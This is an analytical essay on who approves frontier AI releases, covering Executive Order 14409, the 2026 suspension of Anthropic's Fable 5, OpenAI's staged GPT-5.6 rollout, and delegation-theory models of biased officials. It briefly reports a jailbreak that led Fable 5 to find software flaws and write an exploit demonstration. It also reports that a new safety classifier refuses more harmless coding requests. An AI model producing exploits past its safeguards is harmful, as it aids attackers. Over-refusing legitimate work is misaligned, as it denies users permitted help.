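# Regulatory capture and delegated discretion in approving frontier AI deployments

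## Who decides whether a frontier AI model is released

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, such as the newest systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Releasing one earns the developer money and gives users a better tool, but it may also help attackers find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. Until recently, the developer nearly always decided whether to release a model. In 2026 the European Commission gained statutory power to restrict or withdraw a model, and the US government began to delay and interrupt releases through requests and export controls.

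Economists and political scientists have long studied officials in similar positions in other industries. Some of their work is about delegation, where one party hands a decision to a better-informed party with slightly different goals. Some is about regulatory capture, where an industry uses its influence to turn regulation from the public interest toward its own. Frontier AI combines the two problems because the company that wants to release a model also has most of the information an official would need about it.

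### The people in the chain

A legislature cannot test a model itself, but it can pass a law that gives the release decision to an agency, whose head delegates it to a particular person or office. The *principal* is whoever delegates the decision and sets its limits, and the *approving official* is the person or office that finally decides on a release. The head of an agency is therefore a principal to the staff below but answers to the legislature. The evidence comes from the developer's own tests and from *evaluators*, outside organisations that test a model or review a developer's safety practices, often on terms that the developer has had a say in.

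Suppose a town council (the *principal*) appoints an inspector (the *official*) to decide which rides may open at the summer fair. Each ride's owner supplies the maintenance log and hires the engineer who load-tests the axle. The inspector's *discretion* is the set of decisions he may make without anyone else's consent. The council can narrow it with a *fixed limit*, such as a rule that he must never open a ride with a crack longer than two millimetres. The inspector's *bias* is the gap between the decision he prefers and the one the council would want on the same facts. For example, he may like to see the fair full, and so want to open a ride with a rattling gearbox that the council would keep shut. He makes a *wrongful approval* when he opens a ride he should have kept shut, and a *wrongful refusal* when he keeps a sound ride shut.

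An inspector can be biased in this sense without taking bribes or acting in bad faith. One who fears bad press may lean toward refusal, and one who used to build rides may lean toward approval because they trust the industry. Wrong decisions can also happen without bias. An inspector who wants exactly what the council wants will still open a dangerous ride if the engineer's report is wrong.

A wrongful approval allows the release of a model that the principal would have blocked had it known the facts, and a wrongful refusal blocks one that it would have allowed. An *approval* is any decision a developer needs in order to release a model, or to release it without conditions. Approvals can be formal or exist only in practice, and whether the United States now has the second kind is disputed.

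### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. In Section 3, which covers releases, he told several departments to develop, within 60 days, a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold, after consulting White House and cybersecurity officials. Trump also told the departments to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model meets the designation, give the government access to the model, and work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who get it early.

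The access period lasts up to 30 days and ends when the developer plans to release the model to those other trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, and the White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over worries about American competitiveness.

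The order gives no one the power to approve or refuse a release. It sets no standard of acceptable risk and no procedure for what to do if government testers find something alarming on day 29. Its threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that was very good at designing pathogens but unremarkable at hacking would not be covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined, and that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers stay out or if the review is too short to find the risks.

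The framework might have filled some of these gaps, but few people can tell. On 3 August a White House official confirmed to reporters that it was complete but would not describe its contents or name those who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A day later, three sources told Axios that the administration did not plan to publish the framework and would give details only to participating companies (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) listed what outsiders would therefore not learn, including the evaluation criteria, the identity of the trusted partners and the companies covered. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the White House's Office of the National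 Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Unlike in most regulated industries, the public cannot read the rules that bind the officials who approve frontier AI models, although the companies under review can. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much discretion an official had or whether the official used it well.

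### How Claude Fable 5 went offline

The government made its most forceful intervention outside the framework. On 9 June Anthropic released two models that share one underlying system. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had heavy safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), on 12 June the company received an export control directive that barred every foreign national from both models, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Export-control law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as a "deemed export". Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Law's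 *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter.

The reasons are harder to establish. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that the letter cited national security authorities without giving details, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, gives a fuller account. It reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

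Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained his decision differently when he withdrew the controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post in which he referred to an evaluation by his department's Bureau of Industry and Security of the "diversion risks now presented by" the two models. Exporters use "diversion" to mean that goods end up with someone other than the approved user. Lutnick also wrote that the government had spent two weeks with Anthropic ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported for Fortune. According to DW, a letter from Lutnick that Reuters had seen tied the withdrawal to commitments by Anthropic, including one to detect and address security risks proactively.

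The account of the Amazon report comes from Anthropic, which had the most to gain by making it look trivial. The official who acted on the report published no technical finding to compare with that account, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic or the government is right. Anthropic argues that the government wrongly recalled its model for a flaw that competitors' models share, and that applying the same standard to all of them would halt every new release. The government's position, as far as it can be reconstructed, is that a model with unusual offensive potential was released with a gap in its safeguards.

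Anthropic changed the product by adding a newly trained safety classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It reported that the classifier stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

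### The delayed rollout of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director, asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a few partners that the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the model on 24 June with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

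OpenAI complied on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), named after the strongest of the model's three versions, the company said that it was starting with trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", and that such a process should not become the long-term default. Fortune (2026) understood this to mean that the government had to clear customers before they got access, although the wording suggests only that OpenAI was keeping officials informed. OpenAI executives told WIRED, in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, that the company sends the government a list and gets feedback on it, but that they could not share details of how the White House approves the names.

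On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the go-ahead followed further tests by the Commerce Department's testing centre, while OpenAI's technical experts stayed on in Washington to answer questions. A White House official rejected that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide timing and scope. OpenAI released the model more widely on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began.

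### Why critics call it licensing

The White House official could point to Section 3(c) of the order, under which nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. This stops officials from citing Section 3 as authority for such a requirement, but it does not limit powers they hold from other sources, so it is weaker than the bar on mandatory licensing that Axios described. Section 5 expressly preserves agencies' existing legal authority, which includes export control. It also provides that the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue on the basis of Section 3(c) alone, though other law might give it a case.

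Critics base their objections on this combination. In a separate commentary, the Cato Institute called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and said it was in some respects worse than the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) drug approval process, which Cato also dislikes. FDA reviewers work under a statute, on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and companies can contest the result, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private. The technology site The Next Web argued that classified benchmarks, undisclosed thresholds and the 30-day window together create a gate in practice that companies cannot publicly challenge. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, also describes a "de facto" licensing system.

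Cato's case is close to literally true for Fable 5. Lutnick announced that "a license is no longer required" to export the models, which means that one had been required for eighteen days. The episode gives less support to Cato's further claim that companies which refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation, because Anthropic had not refused anything. It says it spent the weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations. If anything, the episode shows developers that cooperating before a release did not protect Anthropic afterwards.

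GPT-5.6 is the more ambiguous case. OpenAI acted on a request with no stated legal force, and Axios' source said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models became unavailable. But OpenAI also acted against its declared preference, two weeks after seeing a competitor lose its best product overnight. Under a voluntary scheme, unlike a licensing scheme, a developer can decline and release anyway, but no developer tried to in either episode. For now, "licensing in practice" is a reasonable inference about what would happen if one did, while the White House's denial is about the law.

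Some critics of the process still support government power over releases. On the day of the directive, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Cato also wants Congress to act, but favors a narrower remit.

### The testing centre

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small centre in the Commerce Department, tested both companies' models. Until autumn 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Executive Order 14409 does not name the centre; the Commerce Department takes part through the centre's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The centre can test and advise, but the order gives it no decision-making power.

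An Associated Press investigation of 8 November, carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the US centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. The department hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of the parent institute has also served as acting director. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The claim rests on their two accounts, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute the findings, while others expect the connection to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

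The centre has also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Mahasenan (2026), in *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns*, reported that the White House told the centre to stop in June or earlier, citing national security, and that testing continued but the results stayed inside the government. Value the Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* attributes the instruction to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Both outlets are minor, so the attribution needs some caution. If it is right, the same White House office asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, told the government's testers to stop publishing, and refused to hand over the documents on the framework.

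Anthropic reported that the centre's researchers had tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That may well be accurate, but the centre has published no report against which anyone could check it, so the public knows the government's technical verdict on Fable 5 only from the company that sells it. Anthropic has also promised government evaluators a significant allocation of computing power and its own technical staff to work beside them, which is hard for an office with $10 million a year to turn down. None of this proves capture, but it does make the centre depend on the companies whose models it tests.

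### Europe's statutory powers, and the missing American statute

Through the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, the European Union's legislature openly gave the European Commission the exclusive power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. The Commission has been able to use its full enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must test them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs to this class. The Commission can demand documents. If these are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can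 reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer may put a model on the European market without advance approval, and the Commission's strongest powers apply when it has found a fault. The European system differs from Washington's mostly in where the power comes from and who can inspect its limits. Anyone can read the grounds on which the Commission may act, the developer has a right to be heard before a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the decision. The Commission still has a good deal of discretion, because its officials must decide what counts as a serious concern and which measures are appropriate. They start from documents that the developer wrote.

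Congress has made no comparable delegation. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that six companies have promised, under the voluntary White House Accord, to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Apart from that accord, the American arrangements in December 2026 rest on the order, its unread framework and whatever older powers the executive chooses to invoke. The developer formally decides whether to release a model, but in practice a shifting group that includes the Commerce Secretary and two White House offices has made the decision.

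That may change. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to widen incident reporting and add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

A legislature that writes such a law has to choose how much discretion to give the official. Tight rules guard against an official who favors developers, but they also keep an official from acting on new information that the rule-makers could not foresee, which emerges every few months in this field. The right amount of discretion may also depend on whether the developer chooses, pays or grants access to the evaluators whose tests the official relies on.

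## How much discretion to give a biased official: the basic model

Economists have modeled the choice between tight and loose rules as a problem with exact answers, at least in simple cases. Bengt Holmström defined the problem in 1977 and published *On The Theory of Delegation* in 1984. Melumad and Shibano extended the work in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (1991), with companies, regulators and politicians in mind.

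The official is biased and knows a fact that the principal does not. She cannot pay him to decide well. She can only fix a list of permitted decisions in advance, and he then picks his favorite. Asking him for the facts and deciding herself would not help, because he would give whichever answer leads to the decision he likes best. Ball and Gao (2023) point out in *Benefiting from Bias* that committing to a non-random rule for turning his answers into decisions is equivalent to offering him a list.

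The basic model rules out payments to the official, although companies often pay bonuses. Amador and Bagwell (2013), in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, mention legal rules and social or ethical objections as reasons to exclude them. Paying a bonus for correct decisions is also difficult in practice for AI model releases, because someone has to know which decisions were correct, and a year without incidents does not show that a release was safe.

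### Where to put the limit

Suppose a model's release can range from 0 (it stays inside the company) to 1 (anyone can use it). Let t be the widest release that is safe. The principal wants the decision to equal t, and the official wants t + b, where b is his bias. She knows b, but she knows only that t is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The loss is the square of the error, so an error twice as large is four times as bad, and releasing too narrowly is as bad as releasing too widely.

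With full discretion, the official always chooses t + b, so the error is b and the loss is b². (When t is close to 1, he chooses a number above 1, which could mean a public release without some of the usual safeguards.) The principal could instead ignore him and fix every release at 1/2. The error then ranges from −1/2 to 1/2, and the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. So if these were the only two options, she should give him full discretion whenever b is below about 0.29.

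She can do better than either by letting him choose anything up to an upper limit, c. He picks t + b when that is below c, and otherwise he picks c. The best c depends only on the cases where the limit stops him, since a small change in c makes no difference to the others. These are the cases where t lies between c − b and 1. With squared errors, the best single decision for a group of cases is the average of t over the group, which here is (c − b + 1)/2. Setting c equal to this average gives 2c = c − b + 1, so c = 1 − b.

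Ball and Gao give the same condition for other distributions of t. The limit should be the decision the principal would choose herself if she knew only that the official had run into the limit.

The loss has two parts. When t is below 1 − 2b, which happens with probability 1 − 2b, the official gets what he wants and the loss is b². When t is above 1 − 2b, the decision is 1 − b, and the error runs evenly from b too wide to b too narrow. The average square of an error like that is b²/3. The total is therefore

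(1 − 2b) × b² + 2b × b²/3 = b² − (4/3)b³.

The formula holds for b up to 1/2. At that point the limit has fallen to 1/2. The official always wants at least that much, so he always chooses the limit and in practice has no discretion.

| Bias b | Best upper limit | How often it stops him | Loss with the limit | Loss with full discretion | Loss with every release fixed at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
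| 0.1 | 0.9 | 20% | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 60% | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | always | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.1, the limit makes little difference. With a bias of 0.3, the principal does slightly better by ignoring the official than by giving him full discretion, but giving him discretion up to a limit of 0.7 produces a loss about a third smaller than ignoring him would.

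The best limit does not change what the official does with the most dangerous models. If t is 0, meaning nobody outside the company should have the model, an official with a bias of 0.3 still releases it to 0.3, well under his limit of 0.7. The limit helps only with safer models, which he would otherwise release too widely. Its drawback is that even a model that is safe for everyone is released only to 0.7.

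An official who leans toward refusal needs the mirror image, a lower limit of b. If his bias is 0.3 in that direction, the principal should make him release every model to at least 0.3, including those with t = 0. This would be a strange rule for a dangerous technology. It follows correctly from the model, but the model uses squared error, which penalizes releasing too much and releasing too little equally. Few people would weigh those mistakes equally when the risks are catastrophic.

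### Why the best list is usually one unbroken range

The principal could also forbid decisions in the middle of the range, such as everything between 0.4 and 0.6. An official who prefers 0.45 would then choose 0.4, and one who prefers 0.55 would choose 0.6. If all values of t are equally likely, these shifts cancel on average, so the gap leaves the average bias unchanged but makes the principal worse off, because the extra scatter adds to the squared error.

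It can help if low values of t are much more common than high ones, because the official then drops more often than he jumps. Ball and Gao rule this out by requiring that the probability density of t never fall at a proportional rate faster than 1/b. For b = 0.1, the density may shrink by a factor of at most roughly 2.7 over any stretch of 0.1. A smaller bias makes the condition easier to meet, and a density that never falls (where wide releases are safe at least as often as narrow ones) meets it for any bias.

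Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, worked out the best list for squared-error losses in general. They found that it is an unbroken range when the official's preferences are sufficiently close to the principal's. Amador and Bagwell extended the analysis to other kinds of loss. They considered, among other cases, an agent who leans toward higher decisions and whose disagreement with the principal depends only on the decision, whatever the facts. A simple upper limit is then best in a broad range of settings, provided that the density never falls and that the agent's welfare is never more than twice as concave as the principal's. (Concavity here is how sharply someone's losses grow as the decision moves away from their favorite.)

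There are exceptions. If the official's bias changes steeply with the facts, the best list may contain just two decisions. Melumad and Shibano showed that with enough disagreement the best rule is discontinuous, so a small change in the facts can cause a large change in the decision.

Upper limits are also common in practice. Members of the World Trade Organization promise a maximum tariff on each product and often charge less. Amador and Bagwell explain this as a form of delegation, in which the agreement lets a government choose any tariff up to the limit because it knows how hard its own industries are pressing for protection and its trading partners do not. *Delegation Theory and the Delegation of Tariff-Negotiation Authority* (Bagwell and Amador, 2019) applies the same theory to the laws under which Congress has delegated tariff negotiations since 1934. This case is closer to a legislature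 handing release decisions to an agency.

### More bias means less discretion, and more uncertainty means more

The best limit, 1 − b, falls as the bias grows. Ball and Gao note that, more generally, the best limit for an official who already knows the facts falls if his bias grows in every state of the world. Lawyers and political scientists call a closely related result the "ally principle". Gersen and Vermeule (2012) define it in *Delegating to Enemies* as the claim that principals will rationally delegate more to agents who share their preferences, all else equal. They also argue that it has failed in many historical cases.

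The principal's knowledge matters as much. Suppose she already knows that t lies between 0.4 and 0.6, with every value in that range equally likely. By the same reasoning as before, the best limit is the top of the range minus b, which is 0.5 for an official with a bias of 0.1. He always wants at least 0.5, so he has no discretion. When the principal knew nothing about t, the same official could choose anything up to 0.9. In this example, delegation helps the principal only if the bias is less than half the width of the range she considers possible.

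A legislature that cannot predict what next year's frontier AI models will be able to do has a good reason to leave the official room for judgment. But its uncertainty doesn't make him more trustworthy, and if he favors developers strongly enough, the legislature should still prefer a rule it knows to be crude.

A strongly biased official can still be useful if he has several decisions to make. In *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022), the principal gains by linking two decisions, however large the official's bias. Once the bias reaches one half, she should fix the sum of the two decisions and let the official choose the difference between them.

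In the case of two models whose safe breadths are independent, the principal fixes the total breadth of the two releases at 1 and lets the official divide it. He would like both releases to be wider by the same amount, so his bias doesn't affect the division, and he gives the safer model exactly as much extra breadth as the principal would want. The loss per model is 1/24, or about 0.042, whatever his bias. This is half the loss from fixing each release at one half, and it is less than the loss from two separate upper limits when b is above 0.25.

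The weakness of this approach is that a total of 1 is released even if both models are dangerous. It would also be hard to explain to a developer that the official restricted its model because a competitor's was safer. Still, the approach suggests that a legislature can sometimes learn more from how an official ranks releases than from how many he allows.

### When the decision is yes or no

Sometimes the official can only approve or refuse. Suppose releasing a model brings 1 unit of benefit, a catastrophe would do 50 units of harm, and the probability of a catastrophe, p, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.10. The expected value of a release is 1 − 50p, so approval is right when p is below 0.02. The official knows p but counts only half the harm, so he values a release at 1 − 25p and approves whenever p is below 0.04.

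Measure each policy by how much it loses on average, compared with an official who knows p and has no bias:

- The biased official makes a wrongful approval when p is between 0.02 and 0.04, which is 20% of the time. The average p in those cases is 0.03, so the average net harm is 50 × 0.03 − 1 = 0.5. The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.
- Refusing every release is a wrongful refusal when p is below 0.02, which is also 20% of the time. The average p is 0.01, so the average benefit forgone is 1 − 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. The expected loss is again 0.1.
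- Approving every release is wrong when p is above 0.02, which is 80% of the time. The average p is 0.06, the average net harm is 2, and the expected loss is 1.6.

So this official, who has perfect information but gives the public's safety half its proper weight, is worth exactly as much as a blanket ban. Half of the releases he approves should have been blocked. He is still far better than no review, so anyone who compares him only with unreviewed releases will think he is doing well.

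Letting the official decide and imposing the ban produce the same loss when he counts harm at half its weight. The loss from letting him decide equals 250 times the square of the distance between his threshold and 0.02. If he counts harm at three quarters of its weight, he approves up to about 0.027 and the loss is 0.011, so the principal should let him decide. If he counts it at one third, he approves up to 0.06 and the loss is 0.4, four times the loss from the ban.

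This example simply adds up costs and benefits, without squaring errors, but moderate bias still favors delegation and large bias favors taking the decision away from the official. This fits with *Spatial Models of Delegation* (Bendor and Meirowitz, 2004), which found that surprisingly few results in this literature depend on risk aversion.

When the decision is yes or no, the principal can permit only approval, only refusal, or both, with no equivalent of the upper limit of 0.7. If she wants something in between, she has to tie the permission to evidence, as the town council did with its limit on cracks. If she could measure p perfectly, she could write a limit of 0.02 into the law and would not need the official's judgment. With real tests, the right limit also depends on how large their errors are. Alternatively, she can turn the decision back into one of degree with a staged release,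 like that of GPT-5.6, and let the official approve the first stage but not the last.

### If the principal does not know the bias or the odds

Both examples assume that the official learns the facts without effort and that nobody has distorted the test results he relies on. They also assume that the principal knows the size of the official's bias, b, and the probability of every state of the world. In practice, a principal cannot determine b from an official's work history.

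In the first example, the principal would lose little by not knowing the official's bias. If b is 0.1 or 0.3 with equal probability, the best single limit is 1 minus the square root of the average of b², or about 0.78. This is slightly tighter than the 0.8 that would suit an official with the average bias of 0.2, because the more biased official does disproportionate harm. The average loss is 0.033, compared with 0.031 if the principal could set a separate limit for each type of official.

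The principal might instead offer several sets of terms and see which one the official picks. According to *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, this is not worthwhile if her utility is sufficiently concave, and she should set the same upper limit for every official. This suits a legislature, which writes one law for whoever will hold the office.

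The probabilities are harder to specify. *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026) gives a policymaker with a novel regulatory problem as an example of a principal who may be unable or unwilling to state them. There is no track record for estimating how often a frontier model turns out to be safe for everyone, and the assumption that every value is equally likely is made for convenience.

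*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who knows only the range of t and wants to minimize her worst-case loss. If she does not use lotteries, full discretion is best when b is at most one half, and no discretion is best when b is larger. Her worst-case loss is b² or 1/4, whichever is smaller. Any rule that responds to what the official knows exposes her to his full bias at some value of t.

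Despite this, an upper limit of 1 − b is still justified. Under that limit the error is never larger than b in either direction, so the worst-case loss is b², the same as under full discretion. The principal gains from the limit if her guess about the probabilities is roughly right. A tighter limit would be a gamble, because the loss on a perfectly safe model would exceed b².

Rules that use a lottery do better still. He and colleagues give an example with b = 1/2. With probability one third the principal fixes the decision at 1/4, and with probability two thirds she lets the official choose anything from 1/2 to 1. Her expected loss is then at most 3/16 whatever t is, compared with 1/4 for the best rule without a lottery.

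The best rule has a default decision that is always available, a gap above it, and sometimes a further range whose ends the principal draws at random. For b = 1/2, the default is about 0.41, nothing between 0.41 and 0.59 is ever available, and the worst-case loss falls to about 0.17. The gap keeps the official at the default when t is low, because the next available decision is too high even for a biased official. This addresses the weakness of the simple upper limit, which leaves the official's bias unchecked for the most dangerous models. He and colleagues also show that the principal needs to know only the largest value the bias could take.

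It is hard to imagine an agency telling a developer that it had lost a lottery, and without randomness a gap does not improve the worst case. For a legislature that rules out lotteries, the result about the simple limit is probably the useful part of this work.

### If the principal is biased too

So far, anyone whose wishes differ from the principal's has counted as biased. This assumes that the principal wants what the public wants, which is a lot to assume when she is a politician or the head of an agency. Suppose that the public and the official both want t, but the principal wants t + 0.3. To her, the official seems too cautious by 0.3. Her best choice in the basic model is to impose a lower limit of 0.6, so the official must approve every AI model at 0.6 or higher on the scale, however dangerous it is. The public's loss is then 0.072, whereas it would be zero if the official had full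 discretion.

Gersen and Vermeule doubt the ally principle, which says that a principal should give more discretion to officials who agree with her. Following it serves the public only if she shares the public's aims. If she doesn't, an official who disagrees with her may serve the public better, and wide discretion protects him. The White House delayed its order on model reviews because of worries about American competitiveness. Some people would call those worries a bias toward release, and others would call them a proper weighing of the public interest. Whether tight control from above would make the approving official's decisions better or worse depends on which view is right.

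The model also depends on the principal keeping her word. Suppose the official has a bias of 0.1 and chooses 0.6. The principal can then infer that t is 0.5, and she will be tempted to overrule him and set the release at 0.5. If he expects this, he will choose something higher, and she will learn less from his choices. In *Relational delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2007) found that when the principal can commit only partly and the bias is small, it is still best to let the agent choose anything below a threshold, for any smooth distribution of the facts.

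This suggests another problem with the 2026 episodes. When a Commerce Secretary or a White House office can step in at any time without making the reasons public, the officials below cannot know which decisions are theirs to make.

### If nobody can price the harm

The yes-or-no example depends on the number 50. A catastrophe that has never happened leaves no records from which to estimate such a figure, unlike bridge failures or a drug's known side effects, where estimates are possible even if people argue about the value of a life.

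Suppose an official honestly believes a catastrophe would cause a loss of 25, so he approves every release with p below 0.04. If the true loss is 50, he is the biased official from before. If it is 25, he is unbiased, and a principal who insists on 50 is too cautious. If it is 500, approval is right only when p is below 0.002. His wrongful approvals then lose an average of 3.6 per model, while refusing every model would lose only 0.01. He behaves the same way in all three cases and could pass any test of good faith in each.

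People who disagree about how much weight to give the harm from a catastrophe will also disagree about which officials are biased and in which direction. A statute can settle the matter for legal purposes by setting a maximum probability of catastrophe or a weight for the harm. If it requires only that the risk be "reasonable" or "acceptable", the legislature has delegated the value judgment along with the technical one, and the official's view of how bad a catastrophe would be becomes the legal standard.

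## Expertise, and dependence on what the developer reveals

In the basic model, the official learns the facts without effort, but a real official has to find out what a frontier AI model can do. That takes skilled people weeks or months, and the developer holds most of the evidence. If a superior can overrule him, the official may decide the work isn't worth doing. If he relies on the developer's tests, he may learn only what the developer chose to look for.

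### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over the decision *real authority*. A superior who knows little can have formal authority without real authority. She can reject her subordinate's proposal, but any alternative she picks herself will probably be worse, so she approves it and he in effect makes the decision.

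Suppose an agency head and her official must choose among several plans for releasing a model, with different access rules and safeguards. At first neither knows which plans are good, and some are so bad that releasing nothing (worth 0) is better than choosing a plan at random. The head's favorite plan is worth 1 to her, and the official's favorite is worth 0.9 to her on average. She imposes her favorite if she learns the facts, and approves his proposal if only he learns them.

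The agent works only for the cases in which his findings will count. Suppose he learns the facts 80% of the time if the principal never does, and that this share falls steadily as her own chance of learning them rises. Now suppose she gives up the right to overrule him. When he knows the facts, he picks his favorite option. When only she knows them, he takes her suggestion, which is worth half as much to him. As her chance of learning the facts rises, his effort now falls only half as fast as it did when she could overrule him.

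| How often the head learns the facts | How often he does, if she can overrule him | Value to her | How often he does, if she cannot | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 0.72 | 80% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.68 | 60% | 0.74 |
| 90% | 8% | 0.91 | 44% | 0.90 |

A head who can overrule her official but is only half-informed does worse than one who never investigates, even ignoring the time she spends, because her official has largely stopped investigating. She would do better to give up the power to overrule, though a head who nearly always knows the facts should keep it.

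The numbers are invented, but Aghion and Tirole derive the same trade-off between initiative and control for a wide class of costs. They assume that bonuses don't motivate the subordinate and that nobody knows in advance which choice is right. Where everyone knows what misconduct looks like, as with embezzlement, more checking improves behavior. So a head can safely audit whether the official skipped a required test, but second-guessing the official's judgment discourages him from forming one.

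However, full delegation may make the official study less if he already likes a plan he has not investigated and that plan harms the principal. Aghion and Tirole would rule out such a plan in advance, or let the principal keep a veto over it if the harm becomes apparent only later. An official's bias toward such a plan may be the normal case in reviews of AI models, because the developer always arrives with a plan of its own, and an official who leans toward the company can simply accept it.

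A veto also affects which work the official does. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, studied an overseer who can veto an agency's rules but sees only part of its effort. Oversight can raise quality, but the agency puts too much into the effort the overseer sees and too little into the rest. An official reviewing AI models might write long reports of benchmark scores and spend little time on what the benchmarks miss.

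### Asking for advice instead

The economist Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that a head who wants the official's knowledge but distrusts his judgment often does better to let him decide than to ask for his advice and decide herself. According to *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014), this holds when the decision is a matter of degree, errors in both directions are equally bad, and the official's bias is small.

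The earlier scale of releases from 0 to 1 shows why. In that example, the principal could commit to a rule for using the official's answers. Suppose instead that she can't, and does whatever seems best after hearing him. An official with a bias of 0.1 would exaggerate any exact number, so she can believe him only about whether the widest safe release is above or below 0.3. She then sets the release at 0.65 or 0.15, and her average loss is about 0.031, about three times what she would lose by giving him full discretion. With a bias of 0.3, she can't believe anything he tells her. As in the basic model, she then does slightly better by ignoring him than by giving him full discretion.

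The result is different for yes-or-no decisions. Garfagnini and colleagues found that if the principal has no information of her own, asking for advice gives the same outcome as delegating when the advice is informative, and a better one when it isn't. Suppose the official approves every model with a catastrophe risk below 4%, when the right threshold is 2%. A principal who hears "approve" infers an average risk of 2%. A release at that risk is worth nothing to her, so she is indifferent between following his advice and refusing. If he approved models up to 6%, she would ignore him and refuse everything, which is better for her than letting him decide.

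A principal with some information of her own does strictly better by hearing an expert's advice than by handing the expert the decision. Requiring both of them to agree is worse than either arrangement, because an expert whose approval takes effect only if someone else also approves has less reason to be careful. This may count against Lutnick's wish, before the release of GPT-5.6, for all the relevant parts of the government to approve it.

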